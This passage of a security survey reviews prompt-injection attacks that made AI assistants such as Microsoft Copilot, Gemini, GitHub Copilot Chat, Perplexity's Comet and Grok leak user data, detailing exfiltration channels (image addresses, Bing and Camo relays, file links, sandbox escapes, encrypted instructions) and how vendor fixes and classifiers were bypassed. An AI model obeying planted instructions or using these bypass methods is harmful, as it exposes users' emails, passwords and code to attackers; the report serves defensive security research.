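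Once the prompt was running, it could use any account the victim had connected to Copilot, such as Gmail, Google Drive or OneDrive. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password. To send data out, the prompt told Copilot to add it to a web address and summarise the page at that address. Copilot had to request the page to summarise it, and the request delivered the data. Varonis also describes encoding the data in Base64, as Radware had done in ShadowLeak, so that filters looking for passwords would be less likely to detect it.

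Reprompt had also sent data out by having Copilot open web addresses. The prompts Varonis published for CoSnitch do not tell Copilot to repeat any action, so either the check on the first request did not apply to page summaries or it failed to detect the data. In either case, Copilot could still make up a new address containing private information and send a request to it.

The theft by link in CoSnitch did not depend on Copilot's memory, but a prompt could steal that memory along with past chats. Separately, a web page with hidden text could plant a lasting instruction in memory when the user asked Copilot to summarise the page. In one example, the planted instruction made Copilot tell the user that a known software flaw posed no risk. Changing a password or logging out does not remove such an instruction. Varonis calls it permanent, but users can delete it in Copilot's settings if they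 know to look there.

Rehberger had planted memories in the consumer Copilot through uploaded files, and those attacks were reported as fixed on 6 December 2025. Varonis reported CoSnitch the same month but does not give the day, so its memory test may have come before that fix. If the test came later, the fix had covered uploaded files but not web pages.

Microsoft shipped its patches on 18 August 2026, about eight months after the report. In its advisory for CVE-2026-24301, published the same day, Microsoft gave the flaw a score of 8.8, higher than SearchLeak's because the assessment also counts disruption of the service and changes to data, such as planted memories. The company credited three people, one from Varonis, one from Microsoft and one with no stated employer. It did not specify what each contributed, but if they found the flaw separately, an attacker could have found it too.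 Varonis saw no sign that anyone had, and Microsoft's advisories list both CoSnitch and SearchLeak as not exploited.

### Which parts came back

| Attack | Product | Entry | Channel | Report date | Fix date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Link text that runs by itself | Web address opened by Copilot | August 2025, according to one weak source | 13 January 2026, according to the same source |
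| Copirate 365 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Shared document | Font in a page preview | 16 October 2025 | 5 March 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Link text that runs by itself | Image request passed on by Bing | Not published | By 4 June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | Link text plus an undocumented field | Web address opened by Copilot | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 |

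SearchLeak's prompt seems to have got in through a link because Microsoft had left one version of Copilot unprotected. Whatever Microsoft did about prompts in links to Copilot Personal, it had not done the same for Enterprise Search by the time Varonis tried them there. OpenAI had left ChatGPT's phone apps exposed in the same way. SearchLeak's method of sending data out was new to Copilot, but after the Teams example the year before, Microsoft could have searched its list of approved domains for other services that fetch outside addresses.

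CoSnitch is harder to classify because Varonis reported it in December, before Microsoft fixed the similar Reprompt attack in January, but did not publish it until August. The researchers were therefore not responding to the Reprompt patch. Microsoft already had Varonis's reports of both attacks when it released that patch, and it took another 217 days to release one for CoSnitch.

Varonis's two accounts of the q field also differ. The text ran by itself in Reprompt but only filled the box in CoSnitch, though Varonis reported CoSnitch before the Reprompt patch. Microsoft may have changed the q field before January, or the CoSnitch account may describe how Copilot worked later in 2026. If the January patch stopped the text from running, CoSnitch became a bypass on the day the patch came out, because the undocumented field got around that change.

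Microsoft could have made both attacks on Copilot Personal much less useful to attackers by restricting the addresses Copilot opened. In his account of Copirate, Rehberger wrote that he did not think the Copilot products yet had a rule like OpenAI's, which limits automatic requests to addresses that are already public. That rule would have blocked a request to an address ending in Ana's password, whether the prompt came from a link, a document or a planted memory.

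## ReLeak and the exits opened by Copilot's new tools, July to December 2026

Microsoft announced on 4 June 2026 that it had fixed SearchLeak. Between 29 July and 20 August, the research team Cato AI Labs reported three more ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, one of which again sent the data out through Bing. The same team, then called Aim Labs and part of Aim Security, had found EchoLeak in 2025. The network security company Cato Networks bought Aim Security that September.

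Simonovich (2026) described the three attacks for Cato in *ReLeak* on 3 December, after Microsoft had fixed them all. Each was zero-click and began as EchoLeak had, with an email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary work question. The victim did not have to read the email or, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), approve any permissions.

The attacks differed in how the data left.

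| Where Copilot put the data | What contacted the attacker's server | Catalogue number | Fix date | Days from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The address of an image in its answer | Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November | 87 to 109 |
| A link in a file it created | Microsoft's background file processing | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November | 83 to 105 |
| A program it ran | Copilot's code environment | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September | 28 to 50 |

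The last column gives ranges because Cato sent its reports over three weeks. The fix dates come from *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026).

### Past the injection classifier again

Microsoft's injection classifiers blocked none of the three attacks. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot would not carry out direct commands from an email but could be fooled by instructions that looked like legitimate requests. EchoLeak's email had passed the classifiers in a similar way.

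Microsoft may well have trained the classifiers to detect EchoLeak's email, but that would not have helped much against an email with different wording. More than a year after the EchoLeak fix, an outsider could still get instructions to Copilot's model by sending one message.

### Bing as a relay for the second time

In the first attack, Copilot put confidential information into the address of an image in its answer, and Bing passed the request on to the attacker's server, as it had in SearchLeak.

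Suppose Ana asks Copilot when the next budget meeting is. Copilot retrieves several emails about budgets, including one from the attacker. Copilot follows the instructions in that email, finds the message with Ana's login code, and adds an image to its answer. The code reaches the attacker through Bing.

Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, notes that SearchLeak had used a similar channel but needed at least one click. The click only delivered the prompt. Once Copilot had started on the attacker's request, the browser loaded the image without further action by the victim. Cato delivered the prompt by email instead, so no click was needed.

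The change also had a drawback for the attacker, because the email had no effect until a question made Copilot retrieve it. An attacker who needed a login code at a particular moment might still have preferred the link.

It is harder to tell whether Cato bypassed the SearchLeak fix. SearchLeak combined three weaknesses: Copilot ran text from a link as a prompt, the browser loaded an image before a safeguard had cleaned the answer, and Bing fetched outside addresses. Varonis says Microsoft patched SearchLeak but doesn't say which of these weaknesses the patch addressed.

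Cato's attack arrived by email, so if Microsoft only stopped links from running prompts, Cato did not have to bypass the fix. The Bing attack would then simply be a case of a reused relay.

Microsoft may instead have made the safeguard clean each answer before the browser displayed it. That safeguard dealt with HTML, and SearchLeak's image was an HTML tag. Punto Informatico describes Cato's image as Markdown, which the chat page itself converts into an image, so the safeguard might never have applied to it. In that case, Cato would have bypassed the change only if Microsoft had meant it to stop outside images in every format.

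The case for a bypass would be much stronger if Microsoft had restricted Bing itself. Varonis had used Bing's search-by-image function, and Microsoft could have blocked Copilot's page from sending requests to it. Cato would then have needed a way around the block or another Bing function that fetched outside addresses. Antipov refers only to Bing's search infrastructure, which fits either possibility.

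The Bing attack therefore reused a relay and may also have bypassed the SearchLeak fix. Whatever Microsoft had changed, Copilot's page could still send data out through Bing when Cato reported the attack, at least 55 days after Microsoft had called SearchLeak fully mitigated.

Microsoft also had a public warning about relays in general. Varonis's SearchLeak report of 15 June advised security teams to review Content Security Policies for approved domains that fetch addresses supplied by users. Companies that use Copilot could not do this themselves, because Microsoft sets the policy for Copilot's page. Cato's first report reached Microsoft 44 days after the SearchLeak report was published.

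Microsoft fixed the Bing flaw last of the three, although it already knew about the relay. It has not explained why. One possible reason is that Copilot's answers legitimately show pictures through Bing, so removing Bing from the list of approved domains would have broken them.

Severity scores do not show whether removing the click made the Bing route more dangerous. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that the US National Vulnerability Database scored SearchLeak 7.5, a point higher than Microsoft did. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reports a score of 10 out of 10, probably a misreading of Microsoft's separate "critical" label. Cato's Bing attack had no public score when Cato disclosed it, because the CVE catalogue still listed its number as reserved.

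### Links in files that nobody opened

Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them in OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage services. In the second attack, the planted instructions made Copilot create such a file with a link whose address contained confidential data. Microsoft's servers then processed the file in the background and contacted that address. In Cato's tests, this happened one to eight minutes after the chat ended, even if the employee never opened the file.

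The defences that EchoLeak had to overcome did not help here, because the link was in a file instead of an answer and the request came from Microsoft's servers instead of the user's browser. Ana could have read Copilot's answer, seen nothing wrong and closed the chat before any data left.

The delay slightly reduces the danger for short-lived secrets. Many login codes expire after a few minutes, so an attacker might receive Ana's code too late to use it. A password, a contract or a list of salaries would still be valuable.

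Radware's ShadowLeak attack on ChatGPT also sent data from the vendor's servers, but in that attack ChatGPT itself opened the attacker's address. Copilot only had to write a link, and a different part of Microsoft's systems opened it. A rule on which addresses an assistant may open, such as OpenAI's public-URL rule, would prevent this kind of leak only if it also covered the software that processes the assistant's files.

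Automatic processing of stored files is less risky when employees write the files themselves, because an outsider has no easy way to add the employees' secrets to a link. Letting Copilot write files was also fairly safe on its own. When Microsoft combined the two features, an outsider's email could influence what Copilot wrote, and the processing could then send those secrets to the outsider.

### Code environments that were supposed to be offline

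The third attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs Python programs in an isolated environment, or sandbox. According to Antipov, Microsoft's documentation guarantees that no network traffic enters or leaves these sandboxes. Cato broke this isolation and had a program send confidential data directly to an outside server. ChatGPT's code environment had leaked data through domain-name lookups earlier in the year.

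Network isolation is a strong defence while it works, because it should stop a program from sending data anywhere, whatever the model has been tricked into writing. Its failure is serious because a program with a network connection can send whole files.

This flaw's severity score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 after a review. Antipov does not give the reason, but a likely explanation is that reviewers decided the attack works without any action by the victim. Under the standard scoring formula, CVSS 3.1, an internet attack that needs no account, alters nothing and exposes confidential data beyond the flawed component scores 7.4 if the victim has to do something and 8.6 if not.

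Antipov also warns that companies can use Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio to build their own agents with the same code interpreter. Nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected those agents.

Like Cato, the data security company Rubrik developed an attack that got out of a Copilot sandbox that summer. Lahav (2026) described it on 6 August in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*. The attack began when a user asked Copilot about a document containing hidden instructions, which made Copilot run the attacker's code.

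Copilot's safety layer refused to run programs for inspecting the sandbox. Rubrik disguised the same programs as part of a harmless computing task, and Copilot usually ran them, though in rare cases it examined the code first and declined. Rubrik then gained full administrative rights inside the sandbox and later broke out onto the machine hosting it.

The attacker could then type prompts into the victim's Copilot, read its complete answers and decide what to ask next. Lahav calls this remote prompt execution and acknowledges that it is closely related to the method of control in Reprompt, in which Varonis's server also sent Copilot a series of instructions. Reprompt relied on Copilot's normal ability to open web addresses, whereas ChatMate created a connection from an environment that was supposed to have none.

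The ChatMate flaw, CVE-2026-32193, has a severity score of 8.8. Its CVE number differs from that of Cato's flaw, which suggests that Microsoft considered them separate. It is unclear whether Microsoft had fixed the ChatMate flaw before Cato ran its tests, so there is no good reason to call Cato's attack a bypass of that fix.

Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out tasks in Outlook, Teams and SharePoint with the user's permissions, had the same kind of problem. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* demonstrates an attack through a Skill, a downloadable package of instructions and scripts that users can add to the agent. The victim asks Cowork to check a contract against a proposal, using a Skill for comparing documents. The Skill produces a full report, but one of its scripts also bypasses the sandbox's network restrictions and contacts the attacker's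 server.

The script repeatedly collects commands from that server, runs them and sends back the results. The attacker can use it to read the victim's emails, files and chat history. Clicking the stop button ends the agent's turn but not the programs already running in the background, so the theft can continue.

In this demonstration the victim had installed the attacker's code, which requires more from the victim than receiving an email. PromptArmor says that planted instructions could also have exploited the flaw by manipulating Cowork into running such code. It reported the flaw on 24 June, and Microsoft had mitigated it by 19 August, 56 days later.

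Cowork had already leaked data in another way. In May, *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) described how the agent could email its own user without approval. These emails could contain images from outside servers, and opening one could send data to an attacker. The data could include OneDrive download links that worked without a login, which would let the attacker download the files.

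### AI agents that searched for the flaws

Cato used AI agents to find the weaknesses behind ReLeak. Under the researchers' direction, the agents created test scenarios, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next tests accordingly. In earlier attacks such as ShadowLeak, people had done this work by hand.

Automation matters most against defences that only make an attack less likely to succeed. If a classifier stops 95% of planted emails, an attacker has a 64% chance of at least one success in twenty independent attempts and a 99.4% chance in a hundred. Agents could need fewer attempts if they learn from each refusal, or more if they keep trying variations of one idea.

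Antipov and Nexo Causal do not report how many tests the agents ran or how much they found without help, so the time the agents saved Cato cannot be estimated. Microsoft can run the same kind of search on its own products with the advantage of knowing how they work, but an attacker needs to find only one route that Microsoft missed.

### Microsoft's reply and Cato's verdict

Microsoft's advisory told customers they did not have to do anything because the fixes ran on its servers. According to the subheading of Faisal's article, Microsoft also said that no customers were affected. The article itself gives only a weaker statement from Cato, that it knew of no affected customers, and Antipov reports the same.

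Cato's statement is weak evidence that nobody used the flaws, since Cato cannot see what happens in other companies' Copilot accounts. Nexo Causal suggests that investigators compare incoming emails with Copilot's answers, its searches and the requests made by users' browsers. That could reveal the Bing attack, because the browser's request to Bing contained the attacker's address. It would be less useful for the other two attacks, which only Microsoft could check for properly because the requests came from its own systems.

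Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The company sells AI security products and so benefits from this conclusion, but the way the attack entered Copilot supports it. The same team again got an email past the same type of classifier and got the model to follow the email's instructions. Aim Labs (2025) had written that, to its knowledge, no administrator setting or change in user behaviour could have prevented EchoLeak.

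The evidence against Microsoft's repairs is weaker for the exits. EchoLeak had relied on a gap in the link filter and a relay in Teams, and neither appears in the published accounts of ReLeak. Those two repairs may have held, which would have forced Cato to look for other routes.

Faisal argues that each new Copilot ability, including displaying images, writing files and running code, opened another way for data to leak. This is true of files and code but not of images, which had already leaked data from Bing Chat in 2023 and from Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. The Bing attack exploited an old weakness that had returned. The file attack and the sandbox escapes exploited new tools, although the sandboxes failed because of flaws in their own safeguards. Cowork's emails combined the two, since a new ability to send messages gave attackers another place to leak data through images.

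If Microsoft had completely closed the Bing relay in June, it would have prevented only one of Cato's three ReLeak attacks. Reddy and Gujral had proposed in 2025 that Copilot use outside emails only when the user asks for them. Each ReLeak attack depended on Copilot retrieving an outsider's email for an unrelated question, so this restriction could have stopped all three. It would not have stopped ChatMate or the malicious Skill, because in those cases the victim had asked Copilot to use the attacker's file.

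## Fixes that failed and fixes that held at Google, GitHub, Perplexity and xAI, 2023 to 2026

Researchers also bypassed restrictions at vendors other than OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2023 Google gave its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, access to users' Gmail, Docs and Drive. Bard could display images, but its Content Security Policy let the browser load them only from Google's domains.

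Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes how Rehberger got data out through one of those domains. Google Apps Script lets anyone write a program and run it by opening an address on script.google.com. Rehberger wrote one that copied any text added to its address into his Google Doc. Instructions in a shared document made Bard put the first 20 words of the chat into an image address that led to this program. The victim did not have to accept the document, because an attacker can share one with anybody.

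A second team found another way around the policy the same month. According to Carta (2024) in *We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000*, the team noticed that the list of approved domains included googleusercontent.com, where Google's cloud customers can run their own servers. The policy would have allowed an image from such a server, but Bard refused requests that named the domain. The team therefore disguised part of the server's name and used a google.com address that redirected to the server. Both domains were on the list, so the browser allowed the redirect.

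Neither account suggests that Google added the policy in response to an earlier report. If the policy was part of Bard's original design, both teams bypassed a precaution rather than a fix.

Rehberger reported his attack on 19 September 2023, and Google confirmed a month later that it had fixed the flaw. Google had not changed the policy, and Bard still displayed images. Rehberger guessed that a new filter stopped Bard from adding data to image addresses.

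Attackers could also use Apps Script in Colab, Google's tool for running Python in a browser. Colab showed a warning page before opening a link, but Embrace The Red found in 2024 that the warning did not appear for Google's own domains, so a link to an Apps Script program opened directly. This is close to a reused relay, since Google already knew about Apps Script from the Bard report. Other companies also trusted Google's domains. In January 2026 Willison described an attack on the email program Superhuman, which allowed images from docs.google.com. The attacker collected the victim's emails in a Google Form on that domain.

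### Whether Google's image restriction lasted

In 2025 Tenable looked for ways to steal what Gemini had saved about its users. *The Trifecta* reports that Gemini no longer displayed outside images and had changed how it handled links. This is fairly good evidence that the restriction had lasted, because images would have been the easiest route and Tenable had to look for another. It does not show whether anyone had retried Rehberger's Apps Script method.

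On 4 April 2025 Tenable reported that a website could add an attacker's text to a visitor's Google search history, which Gemini read to personalise its answers. The text could make Gemini display a link that leaked the user's saved information or location. Tenable (2025) says Google responded by rolling back the vulnerable model. A newer version of Gemini may therefore have lacked a protection that an older one had.

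Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes a new way to send a user's saved information to an attacker. A prompt made Gemini open the attacker's web page at an address containing the information. Gemini did not ask for confirmation, and the limits on images and links did not apply to browsing. Tenable reported the flaw on 16 April, and Google fixed it on 18 June. Tenable tried the attack again the next day, and it failed.

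The restriction in the consumer chatbot did not protect Google's workplace product, Gemini Enterprise. The security company Noma found that instructions in company data could still make the product leak information through an image, and the attack was called GeminiJack. SC Media reports that Noma told Google in June 2025 and that the companies had resolved the problem by November. OpenAI had similarly left its phone apps unprotected.

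Google made a larger change this time. It separated Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search, a search product that had shared parts of its system, and changed how both retrieve data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*.

A data leak through images came back in Google AI Studio, a website where developers try out Gemini. Embrace The Red's *Google AI Studio* describes a 2024 retest in which Rehberger had only occasional success with Markdown images. He then asked for an HTML image, and it loaded. In his demonstration, one file planted among employee reviews caused a summary of each review to be sent out in its own request.

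Rehberger could not tell whether this was a bypass or a protection that had stopped working. It might also have been possible all along, because AI Studio had no Content Security Policy. Google's security team gave him no date for a fix, so he contacted a Google employee publicly on X on 7 August. Within 24 hours AI Studio was showing image tags as plain text.

### Calendar invitations and a misleading "yes"

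In February 2025 researchers told Google that a calendar invitation could take over Gemini. The researchers were Ben Nassi of Tel Aviv University, Stav Cohen of the Technion and Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach (Constantinescu, 2025, *Gemini AI Compromised Through Malicious Calendar Invites, Researchers Warn*). They put instructions in the titles of invitations, the subjects of emails and the names of shared documents. Hackread's *New Promptware Attack Hijacks User's Gemini AI Via Google Calendar Invite* lists stolen emails and control of home appliances among the results.

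Google already stopped planted text from immediately triggering an unrelated tool, such as one that opens a smart window. The researchers got round this by planting instructions for Gemini to open the window once the user said something like "thanks". Rehberger later used this technique, called delayed tool invocation, against Copilot's memory.

Google then blocked delayed tool invocation and stopped planted text from triggering a chain of tools. Evoke Security (2025) quotes a Google statement that also mentions user confirmations, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers.

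SafeBreach tested these defences in *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026). The old method failed every time, but Gemini would open the window if it had just asked the user whether to do so and the user had said yes. SafeBreach inferred that Google's check compared the user's last message with Gemini's last answer to see whether the "yes" made sense as permission.

The new attack began with a message sent through an app such as WhatsApp or Slack. When the user asked Gemini's voice assistant to read out notifications, instructions in the message made Gemini ask in Chinese whether to open the window, then ask in English whether that was all the user needed. An English speaker would probably take the Chinese for a glitch and answer the English question. The check treated a "yes" to that question as approval to open the window.

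In another version, Gemini displayed the question as link text, which the voice assistant did not read aloud, so a driver would hear only the other, harmless question.

SafeBreach bypassed Google's fix. Its attack made Gemini store a false memory and schedule a daily task to read the user's recent messages, which the earlier attack could not do.

Google's new rules on web addresses held up better. Gemini blocked addresses that Safe Browsing, Google's service for rating websites, did not recognise as safe. It also seemed to block any address with extra data added, even on a safe domain. SafeBreach got round the first rule by redirecting from an approved website to a Zoom link, which made the victim's phone join a meeting and stream video. But SafeBreach's list of restored attacks does not include stealing emails, and the ban on added data may explain why.

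SafeBreach reported the bypass on 17 August 2025. Google had known about the original attack since February, so its defences had lasted six months at most. Google confirmed on 14 November, 89 days after the report, that an improved classifier stopped the new attacks.

The security company Miggo used a calendar invitation again in an attack made public in January 2026. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* explains that the event's description contained the instructions. If the recipient asked Gemini about their schedule, Gemini would summarise their private meetings in the description of a new event and give them a harmless reply. The attacker could open the new event and read the summary.

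The attack got in by a familiar route but sent the data out through a new channel. Gemini did not have to display an image or open a web address, so Google's limits on those could not stop it. The malicious instructions were hard to recognise because a user might reasonably ask for each step.

Miggo's attack may also have bypassed Google's classifiers. Android Authority reports that Miggo's head of research, Liad Eliyahu, said the attack got past active security warnings despite Google's changes after SafeBreach's work. Neither outlet says when Miggo ran its tests, which may have been before the November update. Google has since added further protections against the attack.

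### GitHub's signed image addresses

GitHub Copilot Chat is GitHub's assistant for programmers. In June 2024 GitHub fixed a data leak through images in the version for the VS Code editor by blocking images from untrusted domains (Willison, *GitHub Copilot Chat*). A year later the security company Legit Security found a leak in the version on GitHub's website, which already limited images to domains GitHub owned.

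Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how an attacker put instructions in a pull request, a proposed change to someone's code. The instructions were in a hidden comment, which GitHub allows in the description. When a programmer asked Copilot about the pull request, Copilot followed the instructions and searched the programmer's private projects.

The attacker sent data out through Camo, the service GitHub uses to display pictures from other websites. Camo fetches a picture and passes it to the reader's browser only if the picture's address carries a cryptographic signature that GitHub has produced. Copilot could not produce signatures, so it could not write a new address with stolen data at the end.

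Legit Security had GitHub sign one image address for each letter and symbol in advance. The planted instructions contained all the signed addresses and told Copilot to write out the private text as a row of these images. Each image was a single transparent pixel, so the programmer couldn't see it. Camo fetched the images one after another, and the order of the requests spelled out the text.

Reddy and Gujral expected a signed image proxy to prevent zero-click data theft from Microsoft's Copilot. CamoLeak bypassed a proxy of this kind by having the model choose among approved addresses. ZombieAgent later used the same method against ChatGPT.

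Storing copies of the images would not have been enough either, because Copilot added a new random number to each address. Camo therefore treated the image for a repeated letter as new and fetched it again.

Legit Security used the method to steal the description of an undisclosed software flaw from a private project. It also had Copilot search a victim's code for the keys to an Amazon cloud account. Unlike Schwartzman's attack on ChatGPT, the method was not limited to a small number of requests, so it could carry long texts.

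CamoLeak is best labeled a new channel. It affected a different version of Copilot Chat and used a relay on a trusted domain, so it does not show that GitHub's 2024 repair failed.

GitHub reported that it fixed the flaw on 14 August 2025 by disabling all images in Copilot Chat. Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration* reports that GitHub also blocked this use of Camo. Legit Security's findings came out on 8 October, according to OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025).

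Removing images took a feature away from users, but an attacker can no longer send data through images by fooling a check on the image addresses. Legit Security had also made Copilot put private code into an ordinary link, which leaked the code if the user clicked it. Removing images does not stop that attack, and Legit Security does not mention a change to links.

### Comet's first fix lasted a day

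Comet is a web browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. Its assistant can open pages and act on sites where the user is logged in. In July 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, found that Comet fed web pages to its model without separating them from the user's instructions.

*Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes an attack that started from a Reddit comment. When the user asked Comet to summarise the page, instructions in the comment sent the assistant to the user's Perplexity account to find their email address. The assistant then requested a login code, opened the user's Gmail to read it, and posted the address and code as a reply on Reddit. The attacker could use them to take over the Perplexity account.

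The data got out through a public comment, so an image check or a list of approved image domains would not have stopped it. Browsers normally prevent one website from reading another, but Comet's assistant could read both and carry data between them.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July. Perplexity put in a first fix on 27 July, and Brave found it incomplete the next day. A second version seemed to work on 13 August, so Brave published its findings a week later. Later tests showed Comet was still vulnerable to this kind of attack, and Brave reported the problem again.

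Chaikin and Sahib don't say what Perplexity changed or how the attack succeeded in the later tests. The attack may have bypassed a new check, or Perplexity may not have covered every form of the attack. Brave's word "incomplete" fits the second explanation better.

Other attacks on Comet followed that autumn. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Willison quotes Brave's next report, in which text hidden in a website image steered the assistant when the user took a screenshot and asked about it. Because this attack used screenshots, it gives little evidence about whether Perplexity had by then fixed how Comet handled ordinary page text.

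PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* also describes CometJacking, an attack in which commands in a link made the assistant send out data from its memory. Perplexity reportedly saw "no security impact" and marked the reports as not applicable.

### Grok, which xAI had not fixed

xAI's chatbot Grok was still leaking data in August 2026 through a flaw xAI had known about since June. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes how a web page could steal a user's conversation when the user asked Grok to summarise the page.

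The page contained encrypted instructions and everything needed to decrypt them. A text-only classifier could not read the instructions because it could not run the decryption. Grok could run programs, so it decrypted them and treated the result as its own output. It then added the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and every prompt from the conversation to the attacker's web address and opened it. Grok did not ask for permission or show a warning.

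Adversa reported the attack on 3 June 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and it did not reply when Adversa wrote again on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August, 77 days after the report. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026), published the next day, also found Grok still leaking data.

xAI had not patched this flaw, so Adversa had no fix to bypass. The encryption did get the instructions past filters, but these were already part of Grok's defences.

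xAI had responded in a similar way to earlier reports. In December 2024 Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* showed that Grok could leak user data in X's iPhone app, because the app loaded images from outside servers. According to Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, xAI closed all of Rehberger's reports as "Informational".

Adversa also tried encrypted instructions on Gemini and got it to write text that its safety filters normally block, but did not steal any data. Adversa researcher Utevsky told The Register (*Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*) that the Grok theft does not work on Gemini because programs there cannot reach outside websites. That restriction therefore protected Gemini's users from the data theft even when the model followed the attacker's instructions. Adversa's success rate on Gemini had dropped sharply by August, but Adversa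 could not tell whether Google had changed its filters, the model or both.

### Fixes with no known bypass

Google closed two more image leaks, and nobody is known to have reopened either. Rehberger reported one of them in August 2023, in Generative AI Studio, a developer tool on Google Cloud. Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI* rates its severity as medium, because the tool could not yet fetch outside content and the victim would usually have had to paste in the attacker's text.

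The other was in NotebookLM, which answers questions about files that users upload. If a company used it to analyse its customer list, a customer who could edit only their own profile could plant instructions there and steal other customers' details. Embrace The Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps* reports that Google confirmed the flaw but had not fixed it 132 days after it was reported on 4 December 2023. Rehberger then published his findings, and Google deployed a fix within days.

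| Product and channel or attack | Fix | Known test after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud's Generative AI Studio, images | 2023, method not stated | None |
| Bard and Gemini, images | By 19 October 2023, probably a filter on addresses | Tenable found outside images restricted in 2025 |
| NotebookLM, images | By 19 April 2024, method not stated | None |
| Google AI Studio, HTML images | August 2024, tags shown as text | None |
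| Gemini, browsing tool | 18 June 2025, limits on browsing | Tenable's attack failed the next day |
| GitHub Copilot Chat, images | 14 August 2025, images switched off | None |
| Gemini, misleading "yes" | By 14 November 2025, better classifier | None |
| Gemini Enterprise, GeminiJack | By November 2025, search product separated | None |
| Gemini, Miggo's calendar attack | By January 2026, method not stated | None |

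Outsiders are known to have tested only two of these nine fixes. Tenable repeated its browsing attack one day after the fix and did not report trying variations, so that test shows only that the original attack had stopped working. Tenable's finding about Gemini's images is more informative because it came well over a year after the Bard fix, from researchers who wanted a way to send data out.

The lack of a known bypass is weaker evidence for the other seven fixes, since researchers may not have tried again or published a failed attempt. GitHub's fix needs less testing than most because Copilot Chat no longer displays images. Google's improved classifier needs more testing because attackers can reword their instructions.

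## Fixes meant to cover every channel, 2025 and 2026

Google's improved classifier is one of several defences that don't depend on which channel an attacker uses. Classifiers and training are meant to stop the assistant from obeying planted instructions. Other defences restrict all outgoing requests, deny the assistant one of the abilities needed to steal data, or track where data came from and limit what it can influence.

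### Training, added instructions and classifiers

Researchers often tested defences against a fixed list of known attacks and reported that almost none succeeded. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, using the result of each attempt to improve the next. Their three automated methods were calculating changes to a prompt from the model's internal workings, training an attacking model by trial and error, and repeatedly altering the most successful prompts. They also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers.

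| Type of defence | How it works | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Mark outside text, repeat the user's request or warn the model | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching over 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training | Teaches the model to resist examples of attacks | StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96%, Circuit Breakers 100% |
| Classifiers | Flag suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor over 90%, PIGuard 71% |
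| Hidden tests | Check whether outside text has changed what the model does | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel bypassed in every case |

RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers. The other ten defend against prompt injection.

Spotlighting is Microsoft's method of marking outside text. Nasr and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. AgentDojo's own fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. Many successful adaptive attacks presented the malicious action as a required step in the user's task, so reminding the model of the task did not help.

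The tests favoured the attackers, who had plenty of computing power and, in the classifier tests, could see how confident the classifier was. The results therefore don't mean that a planted email has a 90% chance of getting past a commercial classifier. But they do show that a low success rate for old attacks is weak evidence that new ones will fail. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

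Training also protects less well against repeated attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding work, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one in a hundred would have succeeded about 99% of the time, so some situations were probably much harder to attack than others.

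By autumn 2026, attacks collected in a public competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested whether a stronger attacker could still succeed, in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). They had 16 AI agents work on each attack, sharing notes and their best attempts. The agents had up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios to make a model use an irrelevant tool, such as a health tracker when the task was to book a tutor.

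The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 150 attempts in 87 scenarios and all 320 in 66. Three models with downloadable weights, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each withstood all 320 in only one scenario.

Gemini 4 Argon was both attacker and defender in these results. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked it, Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in all 100 scenarios. A defence based on training can therefore weaken when a better attacking model appears, even if the defending model stays the same.

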